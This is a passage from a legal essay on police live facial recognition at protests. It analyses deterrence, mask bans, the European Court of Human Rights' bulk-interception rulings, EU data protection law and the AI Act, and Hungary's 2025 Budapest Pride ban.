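Attendance figures can mislead too. Budapest Pride drew a record crowd in June 2025, although Hungary had just passed a law that allowed police to use facial recognition against people who attended a banned march. Some people may well have stayed away for fear of a fine while many others came because the government had tried to stop them. The size of the crowd shows that the threat failed to prevent the march, but it does not show whether the threat deterred anyone.

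A convincing study of deterrence would need to compare similar marches with and without facial recognition cameras, and ask people who had planned to come why they did not. Even then, a modest effect would be easy to miss. If facial recognition kept away 4% of a march that would have drawn 100,000 people, the crowd would be 4,000 smaller, and police and organisers often disagree about the size of a march by far more than that. A lawyer who relied on crowd counts alone could therefore fail to prove a real effect on thousands of people.

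### When the state is responsible

A government is most clearly responsible for deterring protest when it intends to frighten people, and it cannot then blame them for being too timid. The OHCHR report, for example, describes authorities using devices that imitate mobile phone masts to send intimidating messages to potential protesters.

Police usually use facial recognition for purposes other than deterring protest, and people stay away as a side effect. The state should still answer for effects it could foresee, but it could fairly object if people feared something that does not happen. For example, someone may avoid a London march because they believe the police store every face, when the system deletes the template of anyone who triggers no alert. It would be unreasonable to hold the police fully responsible for that mistake. But the police control the information that could correct it,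 and people have less reason to believe them if earlier assurances about police databases have gone out of date, as happened in *Gaughran*.

Signs and advance notice help to make scanning lawful, but they can also lead nervous people to stay away, as Carlo did before the coronation. Secrecy would not solve the problem. In guidelines quoted in *Glukhin*, the European Data Protection Board warned that processing people's data without their knowledge is likely to create a general sense of constant surveillance, which can also discourage them. A government that uses the cameras openly has to accept that it will deter some people and show that the benefit justifies this.

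If someone wanted by the police avoids a march for fear that the cameras will lead to their arrest, courts are unlikely to count this as a harm, because the police could lawfully have arrested them anyway. The surveys do not separate such people from others who stay away, but there are probably too few of them to change the results much.

### Carlo's evidence in the High Court

Carlo submitted five witness statements, two of which concerned only earlier stages of the case. The High Court accepted that she knew a great deal about how police use the cameras in London. But her lawyers had not put her forward as an expert witness, who must give the court objective and unbiased opinions, and the judges considered her plainly an advocate against the policy. The court therefore held her opinions inadmissible. They made up most of her first statement and nearly all of her third.

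The judges did not exclude her account of missing the coronation protest, which was a statement of fact, but it had no bearing on the result. In her fifth statement, she said that she planned to attend and perhaps organise more demonstrations, and worried that supporters who objected to the scans would be less willing to come. The judges refused to admit this statement because it added nothing to the legal questions in the claim.

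They were right that such evidence belongs mainly to a challenge on proportionality, which the claimants had not brought. Whether officers have too much discretion depends on what the policy allows them to do, and a clear policy can frighten people as much as a vague one. But the evidence was arguably still relevant, because a measure that keeps people away from political demonstrations is more intrusive than one that does not. Good evidence of deterrence could therefore have supported an argument for more precise rules at protests.

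A future claimant could avoid most of these problems by arguing that scanning a particular march was disproportionate. Several ordinary protesters could describe which events they missed and why, and an independent expert could present a survey that asked about marches. Judges would then have to decide whether they agreed with the Equality and Human Rights Commission that scanning at protests needs a stronger justification.

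### Can cameras protect a march?

Police also have a duty to protect demonstrators. In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988), a case about counter-demonstrators who disrupted anti-abortion protests, the Strasbourg Court said that Article 11 sometimes requires the state to take positive measures. These must be reasonable but need not succeed. The UN Human Rights Committee agrees, and adds that the prospect of a violent reaction from others does not by itself justify banning a peaceful assembly. It also accepts that surveillance can protect the public by detecting threats of violence.

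This argument is strongest when the police know who the threat is. If several men had threatened to attack a Pride march, cameras near the closest stations and a watchlist of those men could help officers stop them. People who would have stayed at home for fear of an attack might then come. In the Home Office survey, 8% of respondents said they would be more willing to enter an area with cameras, so some people do seem to find them reassuring.

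The case for using facial recognition at a protest is much weaker when the police have only a general worry about disorder. An attacker the police had never heard of would not be on the watchlist. In support of the technology, a London Assembly motion credited it with more than 2,100 arrests in London, but most of those had nothing to do with marches. An arrest for an old offence also does not show that a crowd is safer.

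British Transport Police told Jaffer that crime had fallen during its operations at London stations, where the cameras had produced no confirmed match. The force attributed the fall to wider policing and the presence of more officers. A court should therefore ask whether extra officers or bag searches would protect a march as well as cameras would.

Support for facial recognition also varies with trust in the police. In the Home Office survey, 81% of people who completely trusted the police supported their use of it, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. The same cameras might reassure people at a remembrance parade but deter people from joining a march against police violence. Organisers are well placed to know which effect is more likely, so police who want to justify scanning as protection should at least ask them.

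Cameras can also protect marchers from the police. Christof Heyns, who led the drafting of the general comment for the UN Human Rights Committee, proposed wording that recognised the value of police body cameras for accountability, provided that they did not discourage people from taking part. This is a good argument for recording officers but not for facial recognition, because a recording can show that an officer hit someone without software that identifies everyone else in the picture.

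### Laws against masks

Protesters who are afraid of the cameras can cover their faces. The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment says that a mask or hood may be part of a protester's message, and may protect the wearer against reprisals or new surveillance technologies. It says that states should let participants remain anonymous unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason, and that police should not treat a disguise in itself as a sign of violent intent. A United Nations guide to the comment accepts that a state may ban a particular covering, such as Ku Klux Klan hoods, for good reason.

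Several European countries are much stricter. German federal law has banned disguises intended to prevent identification at demonstrations since 1985, although some states now have their own rules. In 2019, France made it a crime to hide one's face without a legitimate reason in or near a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely, punishable by up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. In England and Wales, a senior officer who expects crime in an area can authorise police to order people there to remove disguises. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed making it a crime to conceal one's identity in an area that police had designated because of a protest.

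Governments have a serious reason for these laws, since some masked people smash windows and attack officers, and police often cannot reach them in a crowd. But a general ban also applies to peaceful marchers. The French law can punish someone for covering their face when other people are likely to cause trouble, whereas the Committee's test depends mainly on what the masked person has done.

Even without a ban, wearing a mask to avoid facial recognition can draw police attention. In a passage that the High Court refused to admit, Carlo described seeing officers stop people with covered faces at live facial recognition deployments. She said that an officer near London Bridge in February 2024 acknowledged that passers-by were entitled to cover their faces, but called doing so "suspicious activity" that allowed him to try to stop and question them.

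Mask bans and facial recognition restrict protesters more together than either does alone. A government can defend a mask ban by saying that police will identify only people who commit offences, and defend the cameras by saying that people who object can avoid them. If both apply at the same march, people can remain anonymous only by staying at home. A judge who examined each measure separately could find both proportionate without considering their combined effect.

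## What the bulk interception rulings imply for scanning crowds

Police who scan a march process data about thousands of people they do not suspect, and delete most of it at once. The judges in *Glukhin* did not have to consider these people, because Russian police had been looking for Glukhin himself. The closest Strasbourg rulings concern bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect large volumes of communications without starting from a suspect and filter them afterwards. On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber decided two such cases, one against the United Kingdom and one against Sweden.

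### From the cable to the analyst

The campaign group that Silkie Carlo now directs was the lead applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It complained alongside other organisations and journalists after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American and British agencies collected communications. The judges described the method in four stages:

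1. The agency copies the traffic on chosen cables. This traffic belongs to a great many people, most of them of no interest to the agency, which may throw some of it away immediately.
2. Software filters the traffic with search terms called selectors. A strong selector, such as an email address, picks out a particular person's messages. The software can also run more complex queries.
3. An analyst examines what the filter has selected.
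4. The agency keeps the results, writes reports and may share them with other services, including foreign ones.

The judges held that Article 8 applies from the moment of collection, even if the data are in a code that only a computer can read. They rejected the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference with private life came when its agencies selected a message for examination. But they accepted that collecting messages and discarding them immediately is not "a particularly significant interference". The interference grows as a mass of unread data becomes information about a particular person, on which officials can act, and the need for safeguards is greatest at that final stage.

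### Bulk surveillance allowed, on conditions

The Grand Chamber held that the Convention does not forbid bulk interception. Terrorists, hackers and hostile governments can hide their communications, so states have a margin of appreciation in deciding whether to run such a system. They have less freedom in how they run it, because a secret system that reaches so many people is easy to abuse.

For ordinary phone tapping, the law must define the offences that can justify a tap and the kinds of people who can be tapped, and the Strasbourg Court has also looked for reasonable suspicion. The judges thought these requirements were poorly suited to bulk interception, which is meant to discover unknown threats, so they required end-to-end safeguards instead. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, an independent body must approve the operation at the start, and independent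 bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards.

The approving body must be independent of the government but need not be a court. It must know the purpose of the operation, the cables the agency is likely to tap and at least the categories of selectors. Before using a selector linked to an identifiable person, the agency must record its reasons, and someone inside the agency must separately check them.

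National law must clearly define eight matters:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications;
3. how the agency obtains authorisation;
4. how it selects, examines and uses the material;
5. the precautions it takes when passing material to others;
6. how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must destroy material;
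7. how an independent body supervises the agency, and what it can do about breaches;
8. how an independent body reviews the operation afterwards, and with what powers.

The judges use this list to assess the system as a whole, including how it works in practice and any evidence of abuse, so a strong safeguard can partly make up for a weak one.

### Why Britain and Sweden lost

The British case concerned an interception law of 2000, under which a government minister approved the warrants, so the approval was not independent. Applications did not have to set out the categories of selectors. Nobody checked strong selectors before analysts used them, though analysts did record their reasons for using them, partly by choosing text from a drop-down menu. Parliament had replaced the law in 2016 with one that introduced prior judicial approval.

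British supervision after that point was good. Independent inspectors examined 970 warrants in 2016, and anyone who suspected interception could complain to a special tribunal without having been notified of it. The judges praised both safeguards but unanimously found a violation of Article 8, because later checks did not make up for the ones missing at the start. They also found a violation of Article 10. They said that before an agency uses search terms connected to a journalist, a judge or similar independent body must decide whether an overriding public interest justifies it.

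Sweden's system had nearly the opposite weakness. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a special court had to approve each operation, including the cables and the selectors or categories of selectors to be used. A lawyer or judge normally attended to represent people's privacy interests. An inspectorate controlled the signals agency's access to the cables and carried out 102 inspections over eight years.

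The Grand Chamber still found a violation, by 15 votes to 2. Sweden had no clear rule on destroying material that contained no personal data, and the agency could send intelligence abroad without weighing the effect on privacy. Review after the event was also inadequate. The inspectorate handled complaints about operations it had supervised, and told people only that it had investigated. Between 2009 and 2018 it carried out 141 checks at the request of individuals and found no improper collection. Those findings may have been correct, but the people who requested the checks could not judge how thorough they were.

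The two results show that good supervision does not make up for a lack of independent approval, and that review must be adequate even when a court has approved the interception. This is a difficulty for a police force that relies on one careful decision before each deployment.

### Judges who wanted stricter rules

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed that both countries had violated Article 8 but thought the new standard was too weak. In their opinion in the British case, they argued that collection is already a significant interference, because people who know an agency may be reading their messages can become more cautious about expressing political views. They also objected to assessing the system as a whole, arguing that the absence of a minimum safeguard should lead to a violation whatever the system's other merits.

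They wanted a judge to approve every search for an identified person and to require something like reasonable suspicion. They doubted that a colleague of the person making the request could assess it fairly. They also thought criminal investigation might move from targeted surveillance to bulk interception. Live facial recognition has brought a similar change to the street, where police now scan everyone who passes to find suspects in ordinary crimes.

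Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further and would have allowed interception only of people under reasonable suspicion. He counted 23 European states that prohibited untargeted bulk interception and only seven that used it, and accused the majority of treating a useful power as a necessary one. This objection is strong on principle, but the majority did require more than usefulness. They relied on a British review that had examined secret material and concluded that no alternative could replace bulk interception. Police forces would find it harder to show that live facial recognition is irreplaceable, because they have other ways to find wanted people.

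The majority's approach is the law for now. It makes the outcome of a challenge to face scanning hard to predict, because a government can always argue that its other safeguards are good enough.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

The Grand Chamber had already considered a safeguard that officials could bypass in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which the editor of a publishing company complained about the system for intercepting mobile phone calls. Russian law required a court order, but network operators had to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to everyone's calls. The services did not have to show the operator an order, and the rules prohibited operators from logging interceptions. Judges often saw little of the evidence behind the requests. The Grand Chamber found a violation because the authorisation procedure could not reliably prevent abuse.

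Some Russian courts had also approved the interception of every phone call in an area where a crime had occurred, without naming a person or a number. The Grand Chamber criticised this practice, and Judge Pinto de Albuquerque later cited that criticism against the 2021 majority. An order to scan every face on a particular street is closely comparable, except that the Russian orders gave officials access to everyone's calls, whereas a live scan should leave them with information only about people who match the list.

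In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a Chamber found that judges had approved surveillance without giving proper reasons, which left doubt about whether they had examined the requests. It also applied the safeguards for secret surveillance to the data that phone and internet companies must store about all their customers, and to the authorities' access to that data. This matters for retrospective facial recognition, which searches existing pictures.

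In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), which concerned similar defects, the Court found that approval by Polish judges did not adequately limit surveillance to cases where it was necessary. Under an anti-terrorism law, the security agency could also watch foreign nationals for up to three months without independent approval.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user challenged a law that made messaging services store all messages for six months and help the authorities decrypt them. The judges unanimously found a violation, reasoning that weakening encryption to read a few suspects' messages would expose everyone who used the service. *Podchasov* is the best Strasbourg authority for the view that a measure affecting everyone can be unjustified even when the police have good reason to look for particular people.

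### How closely a face scan resembles interception

| Stage | Bulk interception | Live scan of a march |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An agency copies the traffic on a cable | A camera films everyone in its view, and software makes a template of each face |
| Filtering | Software searches for selectors | Software compares the templates with a watchlist |
| Examination | An analyst reads the selected messages | An officer compares two pictures |
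| Use | The agency reports, stores and shares the results | Officers stop, question or arrest the person |

Bulk interception and crowd scanning both collect data on people whom nobody suspects, and in both a machine discards most of the data before anyone looks at it. The British agencies told the Grand Chamber that, when they searched only by strong selectors, they immediately discarded every message that did not match. The London cameras do much the same with the templates of faces that do not match.

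A face on a watchlist also works like a strong selector, because it belongs to a particular person. This helps the police, who usually start with someone they have a reason to find rather than searching a crowd for unknown suspects. But the extra check on strong selectors would then apply to every face on the list.

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights refused to assume that collecting data about a message is less intrusive than collecting its content. Such data can show who someone is, where they are and whom they are in contact with. A facial recognition match at a march gives the police a person's identity and location, and often their politics, even though the march is public and the camera doesn't capture what people say to each other.

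### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference in the police's favour is that bulk interception is secret, while live face scanning can be done openly. The Grand Chamber demanded strong independent checks partly because people cannot challenge interception they do not know about. London police normally announce live scans and put up signs, so a marcher can complain, ask a lawyer or stay away. A court could reasonably accept fewer checks for an open scan. It would have less reason to do so for a later search of march footage, which the people filmed usually know nothing about.

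Other differences between interception and facial recognition favour protesters. Someone worried about interception can use an encrypted service or change their email address, but they cannot change their face. Marchers could cover their faces, but mask laws may forbid it and officers may treat it as suspicious.

The purposes differ as well. The Grand Chamber accepted bulk interception mainly to protect national security against serious external threats. Swedish authorities could not use the results in criminal proceedings, and British prosecutors could not use intercepted material as evidence. London's police use facial recognition cameras mainly to find criminal suspects. The Metropolitan Police says that the arrests the cameras have helped to secure since 2024 include those of 100 sex offenders, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*.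 Many of the other arrests may well have been for serious offences, but that is still ordinary policing. The British interception law did allow warrants for serious crime, so the Grand Chamber did not confine bulk methods to spying. But its rulings do not imply that states have the same freedom to scan a crowd for people suspected of theft.

A face scan can also lead to a police stop within a minute, while bulk interception can take days or months to affect anyone. An analyst who opens the wrong message seriously invades a stranger's privacy, but the stranger may never notice. When police wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson, they held him for more than 20 minutes and inspected him for scars and tattoos, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

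Police can act on a facial recognition alert so quickly that no outside body could step in before the stop, which makes prior approval more important. But someone who is arrested and charged will come before a judge, whereas people whose messages an agency reads usually will not. This safeguard helps few of the people whom police stop by mistake, because officers normally let them go.

### What each side can take from the rulings

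A lawyer for protesters could argue that an independent body must approve every use of face scanning at a protest. The Grand Chamber required independent approval for bulk interception, even though it described the harm of collection to each person as slight, because a system that reaches so many people is easy to abuse. English judges have called the effect of a scan on a passer-by negligible, but even if they are right about each marcher, someone outside the police may still need to approve the operation. The lawyer would also not have to settle the difficult question of whether many small intrusions add up to a serious one.

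The Article 10 ruling on journalists could support the same conclusion. The Court has given special protection to journalists' sources for decades, so it would not automatically extend the rule to protest organisers. But police who put organisers on a watchlist could deter political activity in much the same way, and it would be sensible for an independent body to check why they are listed.

A government would emphasise that the Grand Chamber accepted mass surveillance in principle without requiring suspicion of everyone affected, and that the Court has accepted fairly broad grounds for surveillance when other safeguards are strong. On this reading, states may scan crowds if they have clear rules, delete data quickly and let people go to court. Police could also say that independent approval is impractical for protests organised at short notice. Swedish law handled urgent cases well. The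 signals agency could issue its own permit, but it had to tell the special court immediately, and the court could cancel the permit.

The protesters' argument seems stronger for marches, and the government's for ordinary streets. A scan outside a shopping centre is open, short and unconnected with politics, so the London system of internal approval may be enough. At a march, the state may be scanning its own critics, and independent approval is meant to prevent that kind of abuse. The Strasbourg Court has not yet applied end-to-end safeguards to facial recognition, and it could decide that the technology differs too much from bulk interception. If it does apply them, it would most naturally start with political demonstrations.

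### Testing the safeguards on one march

Suppose 100,000 people plan to march through London against a new law. Police have intelligence that four men intend to attack the marchers. The police want to place cameras near the two closest stations and use a watchlist of 17,000 faces, mostly those of people wanted for offences unrelated to the march.

| Safeguard | London practice | Would it meet the interception standard? |
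|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds for the operation | The published policy allows scans at public events under threat | Probably |
| Clear rules on whose data police collect | Cameras scan everyone who passes, but the policy limits where they may stand | Probably, for a single event |
| Independent approval beforehand | An officer of the same force approves the scan | No |
| Approval of the categories on the watchlist | The policy lists the eligible categories for each use | Largely, though the police wrote the list |
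| A separate check on each named person | The rules work mainly by category | Doubtful |
| Limits on time and storage | Software deletes unmatched templates at once, and police normally delete the list within 24 hours and footage within 31 days | Largely |
| Independent supervision during the operation | The policy provides for none | No |
| Independent review afterwards | People can go to court | Yes for the scan, but much less so for later searches |

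London's arrangements are in one respect weaker than the old British interception system, which the Grand Chamber found inadequate. The minister who signed interception warrants was not independent of the government but worked outside the agency that requested them. Inspectors also regularly examined individual warrants.

Police would have a good case for looking for the four men. An independent body might approve cameras at both stations for a few hours, with those four faces on the list and perhaps the faces of known associates. It would probably ask why the police needed the other 17,000 faces. The force could answer that the cameras would be there anyway and that officers should not ignore a wanted person who walks past. That is reasonable for a murder suspect. But if the list also includes people who missed a court date over a blocked road, cameras meant to protect the march could lead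 some people to avoid it.

The separate check on each person would be the hardest to carry out. An officer who spent one minute on each face in a list of 17,000 would need more than 280 hours. Police could do the checks as they add people to a central list, but someone would still have to decide whether each person was worth looking for at a particular march. The requirement would push forces towards short lists, which would also reduce false alerts.

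The European Court of Human Rights has also considered where the rules come from. In the British case, its Grand Chamber took account of a public code that both Houses of Parliament had approved. In the Swedish case, the court called it a shortcoming that the duty to keep detailed logs appeared only in the agency's internal instructions. The Metropolitan Police publishes its policy, which is better than keeping it internal, but the force wrote the policy itself and can change it, as it did after Thompson and Carlo sued. The statute that the Home Office has promised could remove this weakness. But if the planned oversight body only supervises forces, police could still scan a march without the independent approval that Britain has required for bulk interception since it replaced its 2000 law.

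Suppose the march passes peacefully, and a month later investigators search the footage for people who sprayed paint on a ministry. Marchers see no sign announcing this search, and police need no outside approval for it, so it resembles secret surveillance more closely than the live scan did. Under the reasoning in *Ekimdzhiev*, an independent body should decide whether the damage was serious enough to justify the search and which parts of the footage police needed. It should also have the power to check afterwards that police deleted any matches for people who had done nothing wrong.

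That body would have to see the evidence. If it received only a form saying that a search was necessary and proportionate, it would be little better as a safeguard than the Russian judges in *Zakharov*. In the British case, four judges who disagreed with the majority about intelligence from abroad similarly argued that a rule against misuse cannot also be the safeguard against breaking it. The same objection applies to a policy that mainly tells officers to act proportionately.

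## European Union law: strict necessity and the limited ban on live identification

The Strasbourg Court has not yet decided whether police need approval from someone outside the police to scan faces at a protest. EU law already requires such approval for live scans in its 27 member states. The relevant laws are the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, and the 2024 AI Act, which bans most live facial recognition by police in public places.

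A directive sets minimum requirements that each country writes into its own statutes, so police in Vienna and Paris work under different laws that share the same minimum. The AI Act applies directly in every member state. Both apply in addition to the Convention, so a search that satisfies EU law can still fail the Convention's requirement that it be necessary in a democratic society.

### Strict necessity and the Bulgarian police records

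Under Article 10 of the Directive, police may process specially protected data, such as biometric templates and political opinions, only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has "manifestly" made public.

In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board says the last possibility does not allow police to search the faces in a picture just because it was posted on social media. Someone who posts a photograph has published the photograph, but not the biometric template that software can extract from it.

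The EU Court of Justice explained strict necessity mainly in cases about Bulgaria, where police had to take fingerprints, a photograph and a DNA sample from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. A suspect known as V.S., accused of joining a criminal organisation in a tax fraud case, refused. The court ruled against such systematic collection in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-205/21* (2023). Police must be able to show that they strictly need the data for a specific objective and that a less intrusive measure would not achieve it. An accusation of an intentional offence is not enough to show this, because the category is so broad that it includes minor crimes and first offenders.

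The case went back to Sofia, where the judges wanted to know whether they could fill the gap by assessing necessity themselves when police asked them to enforce the collection. The EU court's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024) in case C-80/23 held that they could not, because the police have to make the assessment. The police themselves must have a reason for taking this person's data, and a court cannot supply one later. The Strasbourg rulings on bulk interception, by contrast, depend heavily on approval by an outside body.

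A third Bulgarian case, C-118/22, concerned how long police may keep the data. The police had refused to remove a man from their records although he had served his sentence for failing to tell the truth as a witness and was rehabilitated under Bulgarian law. The EU court ruled in January 2024 that states may not store biometric data until death for everyone convicted of an intentional offence. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU*, the court reasoned that not all convicted people present the same risk. The police must periodically review whether they still need the data. If they do not, people must be able to have it erased. The Strasbourg judges had reached a similar result in *Gaughran*.

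MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* explains that this Czech case of November 2025 requires police to separate a general objective, such as a criminal investigation, from the specific aim of processing someone's data. After a protest, "investigating Saturday's disorder" would be only an objective, while "identifying the man who threw this brick" would be an aim precise enough for a judge to test.

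### The Paris organiser who refused to be photographed

The most recent ruling did arise from a demonstration. In May 2020 French police detained a man, known in the case as HW, for organising a protest in Paris without prior notice and for disobedience. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* (2026) describes him as a climate activist who identified himself to police but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed. A criminal court fined him €300 for the refusal, although it acquitted him of the offence that had prompted the request. He appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal referred questions to the EU court.

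In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (19 March 2026), the EU court held that reasonable suspicion of an offence is not enough to justify collecting biometric data. Every decision to collect such data needs a clear statement of reasons, which can be short. The court did not regard this as an excessive burden, since police may not collect biometric data routinely.

The judgment's key paragraphs, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026), connect this duty to the right to go to court. A suspect who does not know why police wanted his fingerprints cannot make an informed decision about whether to challenge their collection, and a judge cannot review reasons the police did not give. States may still punish people who refuse, but only if the police strictly needed the data and the penalty is proportionate.

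The ruling did not itself overturn HW's fine. The Paris court has to decide whether the police strictly needed his fingerprints and photograph. His lawyers have a good argument that they did not, because he had already identified himself and the suspected offence was similar to the one for which Russia punished Glukhin.

The ruling also affects facial recognition indirectly, because photographs taken in custody go into the database that French police search by face. Writing for the campaign network EDRi, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net calls the data collection illegal and wants the databases dismantled (*The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* (2026)). The EU court did not go that far. It set conditions for the French rules, left French judges to apply them, and did not order anyone to delete existing photographs. But if police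 took many of those pictures routinely, the people in them now have a strong case for asking why the police still hold them.

### From one suspect to a whole crowd

None of these rulings concerned facial recognition, and all of them involved someone whom the police already suspected or had convicted. A lawyer for protesters would argue that this strengthens the case against scanning crowds, because if police need individual reasons before photographing a suspect in a police station, they can hardly extract the biometric data of 100,000 people they do not suspect of anything. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board support this view, since they treat strict necessity as ruling out general or systematic processing.

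Police can reasonably reply that officers in all these cases wanted to put the data into a permanent record, whereas a live scan deletes the template of anyone who does not match. EU legislators also accepted in the AI Act that live scans can be strictly necessary in some circumstances, which would make no sense if the Directive always prohibited software from scanning bystanders' faces.

The two arguments are compatible if strict necessity depends on whom the police are looking for. Scanning a station entrance for two hours to find a named man who has threatened to kill marchers could be strictly necessary. Scanning a busy street in the hope that somebody on a long list walks past looks much more like the routine collection that the EU court rejected. The United Kingdom wrote "strictly necessary" into its Data Protection Act 2018 before it left the Union. But its courts need not follow EU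 rulings made since the end of 2020, including all five described here.

### What the AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. The ban covers systems that identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a reference database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the comparison.

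Police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, armed robbery and sabotage.

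Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that permits live identification for some or all of the three purposes and sets detailed rules. A member state can also set stricter limits than the Act or allow no exceptions.

Each use of live identification needs advance approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds the police. That body must have objective evidence or clear indications that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and the scan must be limited in time, place and the people sought. In a justified emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete all data and results. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, register the system in an EU database, and notify the national data protection authority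 of each use. No one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the software's output.

If the London march that four men intend to attack took place in Brussels instead, and Belgium had passed the necessary law, a judge could approve cameras near the stations to look for those four men, because the police would have evidence of an imminent threat to life. But the other 17,000 faces on the London list include ordinary thieves and people who missed a court date over a blocked road. They are not suspected of any of the listed crimes, so under EU law the police could not add them merely because the cameras were already there. Most of what London does with live facial recognition would be illegal in the EU.

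The Act also has weaknesses for protesters. It contains no special rule for demonstrations, so a judge can approve a scan at a march as anywhere else. Some of the listed crimes can be read broadly. The Act does not define sabotage, for example, so a government could apply the word to activists who damage a pipeline. A government could also bring a listed crime within the exception by raising its maximum sentence to four years. This would not work for breaking the rules on demonstrations, because that is not a listed crime.

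### Weaker rules for searches after the event

The ban does not cover retrospective facial recognition. The Act classifies it as high-risk, and police may continue to use it if they follow certain rules.

| | Live identification | Search after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Suspected crime | One of 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
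| Outside approval | Before use, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a suspect |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Under Article 26(10) of the Act, police need no approval to use the software for a first identification of a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". This exemption matters a great deal at protests, where a video of an unknown person smashing a window would usually qualify. Police do need approval when they already have a suspect and want to search for that person elsewhere. The rule therefore protects a known suspect better than a marcher whom police are identifying for the first time.

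The other conditions are more useful. Police may not run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of a crime or a missing person. They must record every search in the police file and report their use each year to the supervisory authorities. For remote identification generally, the Act also requires two people to check a match before anyone acts on it, although countries can exempt police from this if they consider it disproportionate.

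None of these rules on retrospective searches applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for uses such as biometric identification to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line, unless the systems' design changed significantly, so many police forces could have even longer to comply.

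Until then, protesters whose pictures police search have to rely on the Directive, which already makes a search unlawful if it lacks a clear legal basis or is not strictly necessary. The delay matters less because of this, since the postponed rules mainly add records, reports and, in some cases, outside approval.

### Hungary's law on banned marches

Hungary was the first serious test of these rules at a protest. In February 2025 the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced a ban on Budapest Pride, the annual march for the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, members of parliament formally submitted the bill on 17 March, so the government did not have to hold a public consultation. Parliament passed it the next day.

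The law required police to ban any assembly that showed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment to minors, a test taken from a child protection law of 2021. It made attending a banned assembly an infraction, or petty offence, and eucrim's *Hungary* gives the maximum fine as €500. It also let police use facial recognition for every infraction, including jaywalking.

In *Legal analysis*, Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, from four civil liberties groups, explain how Hungarian police use facial recognition to identify people at a march. Police send a still from their own footage to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Its software makes a template of the face and compares it with a register built from identity card, passport and driving licence photos, as well as criminal and asylum records. The system returns codes for the five closest matches, and a police officer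 decides which one, if any, is the person in the picture.

The register matters more than the software because it covers practically every adult in the country, whereas a London watchlist contains people whom police have some reason to seek. At most one of the five matches for each marcher can be right, so identifying 1,000 marchers would also produce at least 4,000 matches to the wrong person.

Whether the AI Act banned this depends on whether the system was live. A government could argue that the system was not live because it analysed still pictures one at a time and a human made the final choice. Simon and colleagues answer that since April 2025 police had been able to connect directly to the institute's system and could open infraction proceedings on the spot. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, identification counts as live unless the delay is so long that the person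 has probably left. A Pride march lasts for hours, so a match made within twenty minutes would count as live, but one made the following week would not.

Their argument about what the law allowed is persuasive, but it depends on an understanding of the system that they had not been able to confirm. They had sent the Hungarian police a freedom of information request and asked the EU's AI Office to get technical details from the government.

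Hungary could also have argued that an infraction is not a criminal offence, so the police were not engaged in law enforcement as the Act defines it. This defence is weak, because a state that could avoid the Act's limits by calling an offence petty would be freer to scan people for trivial conduct than for murder. Simon and colleagues also note that Hungary's own data protection law puts infractions under the Law Enforcement Directive, and that the EU court considers the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label.

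If Hungary's system was live, no exception to the ban on live identification could have applied, because attending a banned march is not a listed crime and threatens nobody's safety. If it was retrospective, the Directive still applied. The EU court had already found "intentional offences" too broad a category for collecting biometric data automatically, and a power to search the faces of everyone suspected of any infraction is broader. Hungary's law was probably unlawful in either case, and after *Glukhin* it was also very hard to defend under the Convention.

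### What happened at Pride and afterwards

Police banned the Budapest Pride march of June 2025. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, registered it as a municipal event, which he argued did not need a permit. Tens of thousands took part, and the march passed peacefully, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march* (2026). It remains unclear whether police identified any marchers by facial recognition that day.

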